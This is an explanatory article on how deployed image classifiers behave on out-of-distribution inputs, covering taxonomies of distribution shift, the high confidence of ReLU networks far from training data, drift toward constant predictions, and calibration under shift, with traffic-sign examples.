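# How deployed neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training data

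## Classifiers, training data and five kinds of unfamiliar input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are now neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled pictures until the outputs mostly match the labels. The developers then test the network on pictures they held back from training, called the test set. If it does well, they deploy it, for example to read road signs for a car or sort medical scans.

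In use, the network receives pictures unlike any in the training set or the test set. For example, snow covers the lens, a hospital buys a different scanner, a new type of road sign goes up, or somebody sticks tape on an old one. Accuracy often drops on such pictures, and a wrong output may look no different from a right one. Researchers call these inputs *out-of-distribution* (OOD) and inputs that resemble the training data *in-distribution*. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in odd data points back to 1969.

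Traffic signs are a useful example because the list of classes is short and public data exist. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) lists 39,200 training images and 12,600 test images for it.

### From pixels to a label

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Successive layers of arithmetic turn this list into a shorter list of features. The final layer then computes one score, or *logit*, for each class, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The traffic-sign network has 43 logits. Logits can be negative or large, and they need not add up to a fixed total.

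The *softmax* function turns logits into numbers that behave like probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with three classes (cat, chicken and dog) and logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1, so the outputs are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The label is the class with the largest output, here chicken, and that output, 0.69, is the network's *confidence*.

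Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the outputs at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so softmax discards any information in their overall level. The outputs also always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so a classifier for cats, chickens and dogs divides all the probability among those three even when the image shows a horse.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the three logits by four raises the probability of chicken from 0.69 to 0.99, and dividing them by four lowers it to 0.42. The divisor is called the *temperature*. Chicken remains the most probable class in each case, so accuracy doesn't change. Training tends to increase the scale. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class. With the original logits, it is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows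 a dog. The loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so once a network classifies every training picture correctly, training can lower the loss further just by enlarging the final weights. A confidence of 0.99 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 99 out of 100 such answers are right. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches the fraction of its answers that are right, and the only way to find out is to measure this on held-out data.

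### What a test score promises

Let X denote the input picture and Y its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of picture and label occurs. Test accuracy predicts accuracy in use only if the test pictures and the pictures in use come from the same P(X,Y).

When the condition holds, the prediction is very good. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison work through Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average over n independent samples can stray from the true mean. With 95% certainty, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than the square root of ln(20)/(2n), which is 0.12 for 100 samples, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. For the 12,600 German test signs it is 0.011, so a classifier that gets 96% of them right should get about 95% or more right on the road, if the signs it meets there are independent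 draws from the same distribution as the test set and nobody used the test images to choose the network.

Images from the road may not come from the same distribution as the training images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the same-distribution assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks. It writes error under the deployment distribution Q as error under the training distribution P plus the change in error from moving from P to Q. Testing on more images from P improves the estimate of the first term but provides no information about the second.

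No learning method can guarantee from the training data alone that a network will behave well on inputs from a new distribution. Zhao gives a short proof, adapted here to road signs. Suppose two countries use all the German signs plus an orange hexagon, which means "stop" in one country and "you have priority" in the other. The network learns from the same German data whichever country the car ends up in, so it gives the hexagon the same label in both, and that label is wrong in at least one of them. Anyone who promises good behaviour on new inputs is therefore assuming some relation between the old distribution and the new one.

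### Which part of the distribution changed

The usual way to state such a relation is to split the joint distribution into factors and hold one of them fixed. There are two ways to split it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each picture occurs, and P(Y|X) is how probable each label is for a given picture. P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) is the range of appearances within a class.

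Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it the same way. For example, a sign classifier trained on daylight pictures may have to work at dusk, when the pictures are darker but the correct label for each sign is unchanged.

Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, when a car leaves the motorway for a town centre, 30 km/h signs become common and 80 km/h signs rare, but each sign looks the same as before. This shift can change the best answer for an unclear picture, though not for a clear one. Suppose 10% of 30 km/h signs and 20% of 80 km/h signs produce the same smudged image. If the two signs are equally common, the smudge is an 80 km/h sign with probability two thirds. In a town with nine 30 km/h signs for every 80 km/h sign, that probability falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.09),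 or about 0.18, so a network that keeps returning "80" for the smudge is wrong more than four times in five.

Whether to assume covariate shift or label shift depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats label shift as the natural assumption for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. The same reasoning applies to traffic signs, because the type of sign determines what appears in the picture. Both assumptions can hold at once if the picture also fully determines the label.

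*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X). The same picture now has a different correct answer, as would happen if a government gave an existing sign a new meaning. Some authors call this "concept shift", and some use "concept drift" more loosely for any shift that reduces accuracy over time.

A sign from a class that was absent from training doesn't fit this scheme well. Yang and colleagues describe it as a change in P(Y), from zero to a positive value, and call it "semantic (label) shift". But ordinary label shift changes only how often the known classes appear, while a sign from a new class has no correct label among the classifier's options.

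### Five kinds of input, and a later regrouping

Someone responsible for a car's safety needs to know what went wrong with an image and what could be done about it, and the factors of P(X,Y) are a poor guide to either. In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues drew up a more practical list of five kinds of OOD input. They needed it to benchmark *runtime monitors*, components that watch a network in use and reject inputs or predictions that look unsafe. The three monitors they tested did little better than chance.

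*Novel classes* are categories missing from the label list. If the German classifier is given a sign that Germany does not have, all 43 of its possible answers are wrong. The benchmark simulated this with two datasets. Belgian signs, from a dataset of 62 classes, stood in for new classes that resemble the old ones. The other dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of everyday things such as dogs and cars. Some of the 62 Belgian classes were presumably not new, since a Belgian stop sign, for example, looks much like a German one.

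*Adversarial inputs* are images that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make the network fail with high confidence. The benchmark used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss. A person would normally still read the correct number on the altered speed limit sign.

*Distributional shifts* are changes in the properties of classes on the list, such as their size, their physical characteristics, or the contrast or brightness of the picture. For the sign classifier, one occurs when a town puts up a familiar sign in an unfamiliar size, or when the carmaker switches to a camera with harsher contrast.

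*Noise* is mild damage to the input, caused by a small sensor fault or interference from the surroundings. The picture of the sign is grainy, but the sign is still legible.

*Anomalies* are sensor failures so severe that the image loses its meaning, such as black images or images with many pixels shifted out of place. Even if there is a stop sign in front of the car, it doesn't appear in the data, so a network that returns "stop" is right only by luck.

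The categories overlap even within the 2021 paper. Snow and fog fit its definition of noise because they are interference from the surroundings, but the paper reports their results under distributional shift. Its example of a novel class is a new type of dog shown to a dog recogniser, but unless the labels are breeds, that dog belongs to a known class and just looks unusual.

Three years later, several of the same researchers proposed a different grouping. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) groups inputs together when similar methods can detect them or reduce their effects. Novelty and adversarial inputs remain separate groups, but distributional shift now has two branches. The covariate branch includes sensor faults as well as weather and lighting, for which a filter or a backup sensor may help. The semantic branch covers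 known objects that look or behave unusually, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector learned from summer pictures, or a truck lying on its side, which a filter can't correct.

The survey also adds a group missing from the older list, in-distribution errors, which are mistakes on inputs similar to the training data. When the survey appeared, the best classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, correctly labeled close to 91% of the test images. It got the rest wrong even with no shift from the training data.

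| Kind in the 2021 list | What reaches the sign classifier | Is there a right answer to give? | Group in the 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel class | A sign type outside the 43 | No | Novelty |
| Adversarial input | A 30 sign with pixels altered to produce "80" | Yes | Adversarial |
| Distributional shift | A known sign with changed size, contrast or design | Yes | Covariate or semantic shift |
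| Noise | A grainy picture of a known sign | Yes | Covariate shift |
| Anomaly | A black or scrambled frame | Not one the picture can support | Covariate shift, as a sensor failure |

The regrouping seems to lose a distinction in the last row. Shifted pixels were classed as an anomaly in 2021, but in 2024 they are grouped with light noise, among inputs that by definition keep their semantic content. A badly scrambled frame has no such content left. Ferreira and colleagues address this only by remarking that the right technique depends heavily on the amount of noise. The difference is large for a car, which can clean up a grainy frame and carry on but needs another source of information when the frame is black.

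### The same words for different things

Papers also define the same terms differently, which is a bigger problem for readers than the blurred boundaries between categories. The 2021 benchmark uses "distributional shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms. Its examples, such as changes in contrast and brightness, don't change the correct label, so by the textbook definitions they are covariate shift. The 2024 survey, which shares several authors with the benchmark, defines distributional shift as a change in the inputs while the process that generates the labels stays the same, which excludes concept drift.

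"Semantic shift" has at least four meanings. Yang and colleagues use it for the arrival of new classes, as do *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), and this seems to be the most common use. The 2024 safety survey uses it for unusual members of known classes and expressly excludes new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it for a change in the relationship between input and target, which is close to what others call concept drift. Zhao uses it for a change in some hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism while the underlying task stays the same. The pedestrian in the winter coat is therefore a semantic shift under one definition and a covariate shift under another. A detector recommended "for semantic shift" might be meant for unusual members of known classes, such as that pedestrian,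 or for new classes, such as a kangaroo.

Papers also disagree about what "anomaly" means. Ferreira and colleagues reserve it for pictures without usable content. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, ties anomaly detection to covariate shift, which would make a foggy stop sign an anomaly. Yang and colleagues use it for any departure from a predefined normality, so if normal means hot dogs, steaks and cats are anomalies. Salehi and colleagues quote the 1969 definition, by which an outlier appears to "deviate markedly from other members of the sample", and point out that it doesn't specify how much is "markedly" or how to measure the deviation. The choice of measure matters because two pictures can be close pixel by pixel and far apart in the features a network computes.

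The least confusing of these schemes is probably the one in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which treats a new category and a changed appearance as separate properties of an input. A bicycle is a new category if the system's list of categories never included bicycles. A familiar street at night has changed only in appearance. An unlisted sign at night has both properties, but a scheme that allowed only one label per input would record just one of them. Adversarial inputs don't fit clearly under either property. Yang and colleagues classify them as covariate shift, but not everybody agrees that they are out of distribution at all.

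### Where "out of distribution" begins

The formal definition of "out of distribution" (OOD) does not settle whether a particular input is OOD. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by trial and reward, gives the definition as P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_deploy(X,Y), and adds that the label "OOD" does not by itself identify what changed. The inequality compares two whole populations of inputs, but a monitor in a car has to judge a single picture. To do that, it needs a boundary around the in-distribution inputs, which the inequality does not provide.

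Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show that the boundary is hard to find even with a change as simple as brightness. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and ran a standard network, a ResNet-34, on each version.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 0.1. At factor 2 the network has lost 13 percentage points but still labels four pictures in five correctly. Treating that set as out of distribution would throw away many correct answers, while treating it as in-distribution would mean accepting about three times as many errors as before. Individual pictures do not always follow these averages. In Guérin and colleagues' examples, one cat gets the right label even at factor 4, while one frog gets a wrong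 label at its original brightness. They also ask whether a dog that is badly washed out at the top of the scale should keep the label "dog". By then the change in brightness may have removed some of the picture's content.

Guérin and colleagues discuss several ways to decide which inputs count as OOD. One is to let people decide. An earlier group had two annotators mark ImageNet-style pictures as OOD and kept those on which both agreed. That gives a tidy dataset, but pictures that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a network. Another is to call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a fixed threshold. This is unambiguous once the threshold is set, but the result depends on that choice, since the factor-2 images count as in-distribution at a threshold of 0.80 and as OOD at 0.85. The result also changes with the network, and it applies to a set of images,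 so it can't determine whether a single image from a car's camera is OOD. Guérin and colleagues prefer to drop the boundary and ask whether the network's answer is correct. They call the set of inputs on which it is correct the model's scope.

A geometric test for unfamiliar inputs seems cleaner. It distinguishes interpolation, which means filling in between known points, from extrapolation, which means going beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, make this distinction exact with the *convex hull* of the training set. A new picture is inside the hull if it matches, pixel for pixel, a weighted average of training pictures whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The test would separate ordinary test pictures from strange ones if the ordinary ones fell inside the hull and the strange ones outside.

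Almost every new image falls outside the hull of the training images. An image is outside if even one pixel is brighter than that same pixel in every training image, and there are thousands of directions in which it could be extreme. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 dimensions each.

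Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so the three authors also tested how often they fall inside the training hull. They cut patches of increasing size from the centers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), CIFAR images and ImageNet photographs. The share of test patches inside the hull shrank exponentially with patch size and was negligible long before the patches reached the size of the full image. The share also fell quickly when they used features computed by a network instead of pixels. They randomly selected some of the 512 features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The hull contained 92% of the CIFAR test images with 10 features, 21% with 20 and none with 30.

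Guérin and colleagues conclude from this that only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution. That goes a bit far, because a point can come from the training distribution and still lie outside the hull. A test set split off at random comes from the training distribution by construction, so Hoeffding's bound applies to it wherever its points lie. The hull result does show that a monitor can't separate good inputs from bad by checking whether an image lies outside the hull, since nearly all of both do.

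Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes even the geometry, arguing that the count of dimensions is inflated. If the pictures vary along only a few directions, their features form a curved sheet inside a much larger space. A point halfway between two training points on the sheet can then lie off the straight line that joins them, and so count as extrapolation even though it is between them. To find the sheet, he trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, on the 128 values in the last hidden layer of small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to rebuild the values so well that the classifier kept its accuracy. In that smaller space, the great majority of test images lay inside the training hull.

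Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Many corners then appeared to lie among the others, so reducing the dimensions can make extrapolation look like interpolation. This objection is weaker against Bonnasse-Gahot's result because he checked that the classifier still worked on the rebuilt values, which a misleading reduction would probably have prevented. However, his networks and datasets were small.

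His other finding may matter more for judging a single picture. Even in the small space, whether a test image lay inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the network would label it correctly. Distance to the training images was a better predictor. Closer images were more likely to be labelled correctly, and the effect was stronger in the better networks. Distance varies by degrees, as brightness does, and the fall from 0.937 to 0.379 has no obvious step that could serve as a cutoff.

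## Why a network still answers, and how confident it is

Softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so a classifier for the 43 German signs cannot indicate that a picture shows none of them. The closest it can come is to give every class an equal probability, 1/43 or about 0.023. Even then the software returns a label, unless the engineers have added a rule that rejects low-confidence answers. Equal probabilities are also ambiguous, because they appear whenever the logits are equal, whether the picture resembles all the classes or none of them.

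A rejection rule works only if confidence falls as inputs become less familiar. The evidence on whether it does seems mixed. One proof shows that confidence approaches 1 far from the training data, but in some experiments outputs drift towards a cautious guess.

### Confidence along a ray

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an operation that leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Apart from this operation, the network only multiplies and adds. Its input space therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits follow a single formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. Such a function is *piecewise affine*. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this property.

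*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this structure to prove its theorem. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is that class's row of V, so each logit is linear in α. The logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and softmax turns that margin into a confidence that tends to 1.

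Suppose two classes have logits 2t and t, where t measures the distance along the ray. The confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10. The input at t = 10 has the same pattern as the input at t = 1 but larger numbers, so it is no more typical of the class. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.99995 from t = 10 to t = 100. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers still accepts all these inputs once t is large enough.

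The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise affine all the way to the logits.
- No two rows of V may be identical within a region, because two classes with the same slope could tie for ever. Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce such a tie.
- The result holds for almost any direction x. The exceptions are directions in which two leading classes happen to have exactly equal slopes, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them.
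- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Some networks don't meet the first condition. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size, keeps the logits bounded. Confidence then can't tend to 1, though it may still be high. Batch normalisation, which is common in older image networks, bounds the logits only for the training set, so confidence can still tend to 1 on other inputs.

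Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of functions that each peak at a training point and fall towards zero away from it. Far from all the training points, the logits are therefore close to zero, and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. The researchers considered it an important open problem to obtain a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

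### Pixels have a maximum

Valid images extend only a short way along the ray. Pixel values are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so if an image's brightest value is 0.5, its values can at most double before it stops being valid. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to camera images.

Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had values above the permitted maximum of 1. After the researchers reduced those values to 1, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 28, about 96% of the random values exceed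 the maximum, so the reduced image is almost white.

So the limit on pixel values removes the mathematical guarantee of high confidence, but high confidence is still possible. These images are weak evidence of how confident a network will be on an unfamiliar picture, because they were found by searching for high confidence.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied less contrived inputs. They trained networks on eight image and text datasets, then tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects and product reviews by new users. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move toward the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the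 network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this solution assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, which is 0.1 each for ten equally common classes.

Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a simple second classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. It scores 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when it separates them perfectly. The distance between the network's outputs and the constant solution generally shrank as this score rose. The score is imperfect, because a test set made up of one easily recognised subgroup of the training data would score high even though the network handles it well. The review data are weaker evidence than the rest, because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident on their mistakes anyway.

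Kang and colleagues studied networks that predict a number together with a margin of uncertainty, and found that the predicted margin widened as the inputs became stranger. The best constant guess for these networks also has a wide margin. They use this result to argue against the explanation that all outputs simply shrink on strange inputs.

Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix W, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear step such as ReLU. Their explanation is that after training, W responds strongly to a few directions in feature space, and the features of training pictures mostly lie along them. The features of an unfamiliar picture overlap less with those directions, so their product with W is smaller. The next layer receives this weaker signal, which also matches its own weights poorly, so the signal shrinks further from layer to layer. By the last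 layers, little of the signal from the picture remains, and the biases determine most of the output.

Suppose a network's ten logits for a familiar picture are one 8 and nine 0s, so its confidence is 0.997. If each of four layers passes on half as much signal for an unfamiliar picture, the 8 becomes 0.5 and the confidence falls to 0.15, not far above the constant guess of 0.1.

Kang and colleagues checked the steps on a small digit network with rotated digits and on a CIFAR-10 network with noisy pictures. In the later layers, the signal weakened as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller part of the features lay along the weights' main directions. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the constant solution. They found the same trends in a larger ImageNet network, and in versions with batch normalisation,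 layer normalisation or neither.

The theory behind this is narrower. For deep ReLU networks without biases, trained on two classes in idealised conditions, Kang and colleagues prove that only a narrow set of feature directions can carry a strong signal to the output. They assume, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs usually miss those directions. They also show that a single bias added at the end depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias matches the best constant guess if the classes appear in the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set.

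Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, the features grew in every layer and the outputs moved away from the constant solution. They suggest that an attack designed to change the output may align the features with the weights. The second exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur moved its estimates towards the constant, but scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away from it, towards older ages. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, though Kang and colleagues say they are not sure. In both cases an unfamiliar input strongly activated features that the network uses, which is the opposite of what their mechanism requires.

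### Whether the two findings conflict

The proof by Hein and colleagues concerns inputs that keep the same pattern while their size increases without limit. Kang and colleagues' experiments instead change the pattern and leave the input's size roughly unchanged, and their theory explicitly assumes inputs of limited size.

Both effects can occur in one network, because the drift towards caution depends on the input's direction, while the theorem describes what happens when the input is large enough to outweigh that drift. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. Suppose a familiar pattern produces a gap of 10 between two logits, and an unfamiliar pattern of the same size produces a gap of only 0.1 because it overlaps little with the weights. The confidences are 0.99995 and 0.52. If the unfamiliar pattern becomes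 100 times larger, its gap also reaches 10 and its confidence rises to 0.99995.

For camera pictures, the experiments are the better guide, because the limits on pixel values rule out a hundredfold increase. But a network's output can move towards the constant guess without reaching it. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test set and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, for which all ten of its possible answers are wrong. Kang and colleagues would predict a drop, but 0.80 is still eight times the confidence of the constant guess.

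An ordinary classifier would still answer even if it reverted completely to its best constant guess, because that guess is a distribution over the known classes. Kang and colleagues therefore trained other networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten balanced classes, always choosing the same label earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As inputs became less like the training data, these networks declined more often, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. Both kinds of network earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the reward-predicting networks did increasingly better than the classifiers as the data shifted.

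### Training against far-away confidence

Another approach is to train the network to be unsure about inputs that are clearly foreign. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise images and penalised high confidence on them. In a stronger version they first altered each noise image, within a set limit, to raise the network's confidence as far as possible, and then penalised the result. The average confidences of their CIFAR-10 networks were:

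| Input | Ordinary training | With noise images | With altered noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The stronger training hardly changed the test error, which was 8.4% compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. It brought large gains on noise and house numbers but none on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look broadly like those in the training set. The theorem still applies, though the stronger training raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. It left the factor at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

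Rashid and colleagues instead changed the output formula with a method called PreLoad, which adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the final features. The extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with only positive weights, so it grows faster than the others when the features grow. In the example with logits 2t and t, suppose the extra logit is t² − 5. At t = 1 the confidence in the leading known class is still 0.73, but at t = 5 it is about 0.00005 and the extra class has nearly all the probability. They prove that no known class's confidence can approach 1 as an input is scaled up without limit, and that in ReLU networks the extra class ends up with the highest confidence in almost every direction of scaling.

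PreLoad was tested on random inputs scaled by 10,000, far outside the range of any image. Each detector's threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. At that setting, ordinary networks accepted more than 99% of the far-away inputs, while PreLoad accepted none on any of five datasets. Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a network to give every class equal probability on a large set of unrelated images, also accepted nearly all the far-away inputs in most tests.

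The squared term seems to matter much less on realistic images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, an ordinary network accepted 51.1% of unfamiliar images on average, PreLoad accepted 6.0%, and a network with a plain extra class, without the squares, accepted 5.7%. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Both had trained on 300,000 unrelated images labelled as the extra class, and that training probably accounts for most of the improvement on realistic images.

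### Calibration when conditions change

Many changed inputs still have a correct label, and for these a network's confidence should fall in step with its accuracy. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 54 are right, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 18 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

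A low ECE doesn't make a network useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model which returns the class proportions for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. This is the constant solution of Kang and colleagues, so a network that reverted to it completely would be calibrated, provided the class proportions had not changed. A network is overconfident under shift when its accuracy falls faster than its predictions revert to the constant solution.

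Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 80 distortions, 16 types at five strengths each. Across the methods, both accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion increased. The standard correction, choosing a temperature that made confidence match accuracy on held-out clean data, worked on clean and slightly shifted pictures but worked less well as the shift grew. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When the researchers showed letters to digit classifiers, which had no correct label to choose, most methods still gave high-confidence answers.

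*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older network designs with three newer ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary test pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On a freshly collected ImageNet test set, the ECE of the older networks rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by between 0.022 and 0.037.

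The improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks, but the newer ones were underconfident to begin with. Correcting that underconfidence on clean data means it no longer offsets the effect of shift. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean pictures from 0.094 to 0.016. But under the two strongest levels of distortion, it made calibration worse than no correction for EVA, another of the newer networks. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on pictures of skin lesions, calibration error rose with distortion in the newer designs too. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to extensive training on similar pictures, not to the design of the networks.

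Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as new mammography scanners and new camera locations. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Adding unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the temperature, about a tenth as many as the calibration images, also improved single networks' calibration under shift. However, it often worsened calibration on familiar data, and for ensembles it tended to worsen calibration under shift too. The best results overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, correcting each one's temperature on ordinary data and then averaging their predictions.

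Pretraining did not prevent severe overconfidence on satellite pictures with simulated cloud. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained simple classifiers on the features of 16 image networks, nearly all of them pretrained, and left the networks unchanged. On clean pictures, the average accuracy was 0.84 and the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 for both the satellite-trained and the general-purpose groups. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15, and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures made no difference. At the middle cloud level, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned their networks and tested milder, real changes, so these results don't contradict theirs. The heaviest cloud also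 covers the whole picture, so some pictures may have been impossible for anyone to label correctly.

Lehmann and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' features. Distortion changed the arrangement of the features less in networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures than in those pretrained on everyday photographs, but the first group lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A classifier that receives nearly the same features is unlikely to lower its confidence much. This may be a case where the reversion described by Kang and colleagues doesn't start, but the similarity measure doesn't depend on the overall size of the features, so it can't be used to tell whether they shrank. The link between stable features and overconfidence is also only a correlation, and Panopticon, whose features changed little, was the least overconfident network of all.

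## Objects of a class the network never learned

The German traffic sign benchmark has 43 classes, including eight speed limits, but none for 40 km/h. A classifier trained on it will always mislabel a 40 km/h sign, and more training on the same classes can't fix this. It could still classify other kinds of unfamiliar input correctly, if only by luck.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that ordinary training doesn't teach a network to be unsure about a sign from a class it never learned. Training computes the loss only on pictures of known classes, so the network's confidence on an unfamiliar 40 sign is a by-product of what it learned about the classes it was trained on.

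### The arithmetic of novel inputs

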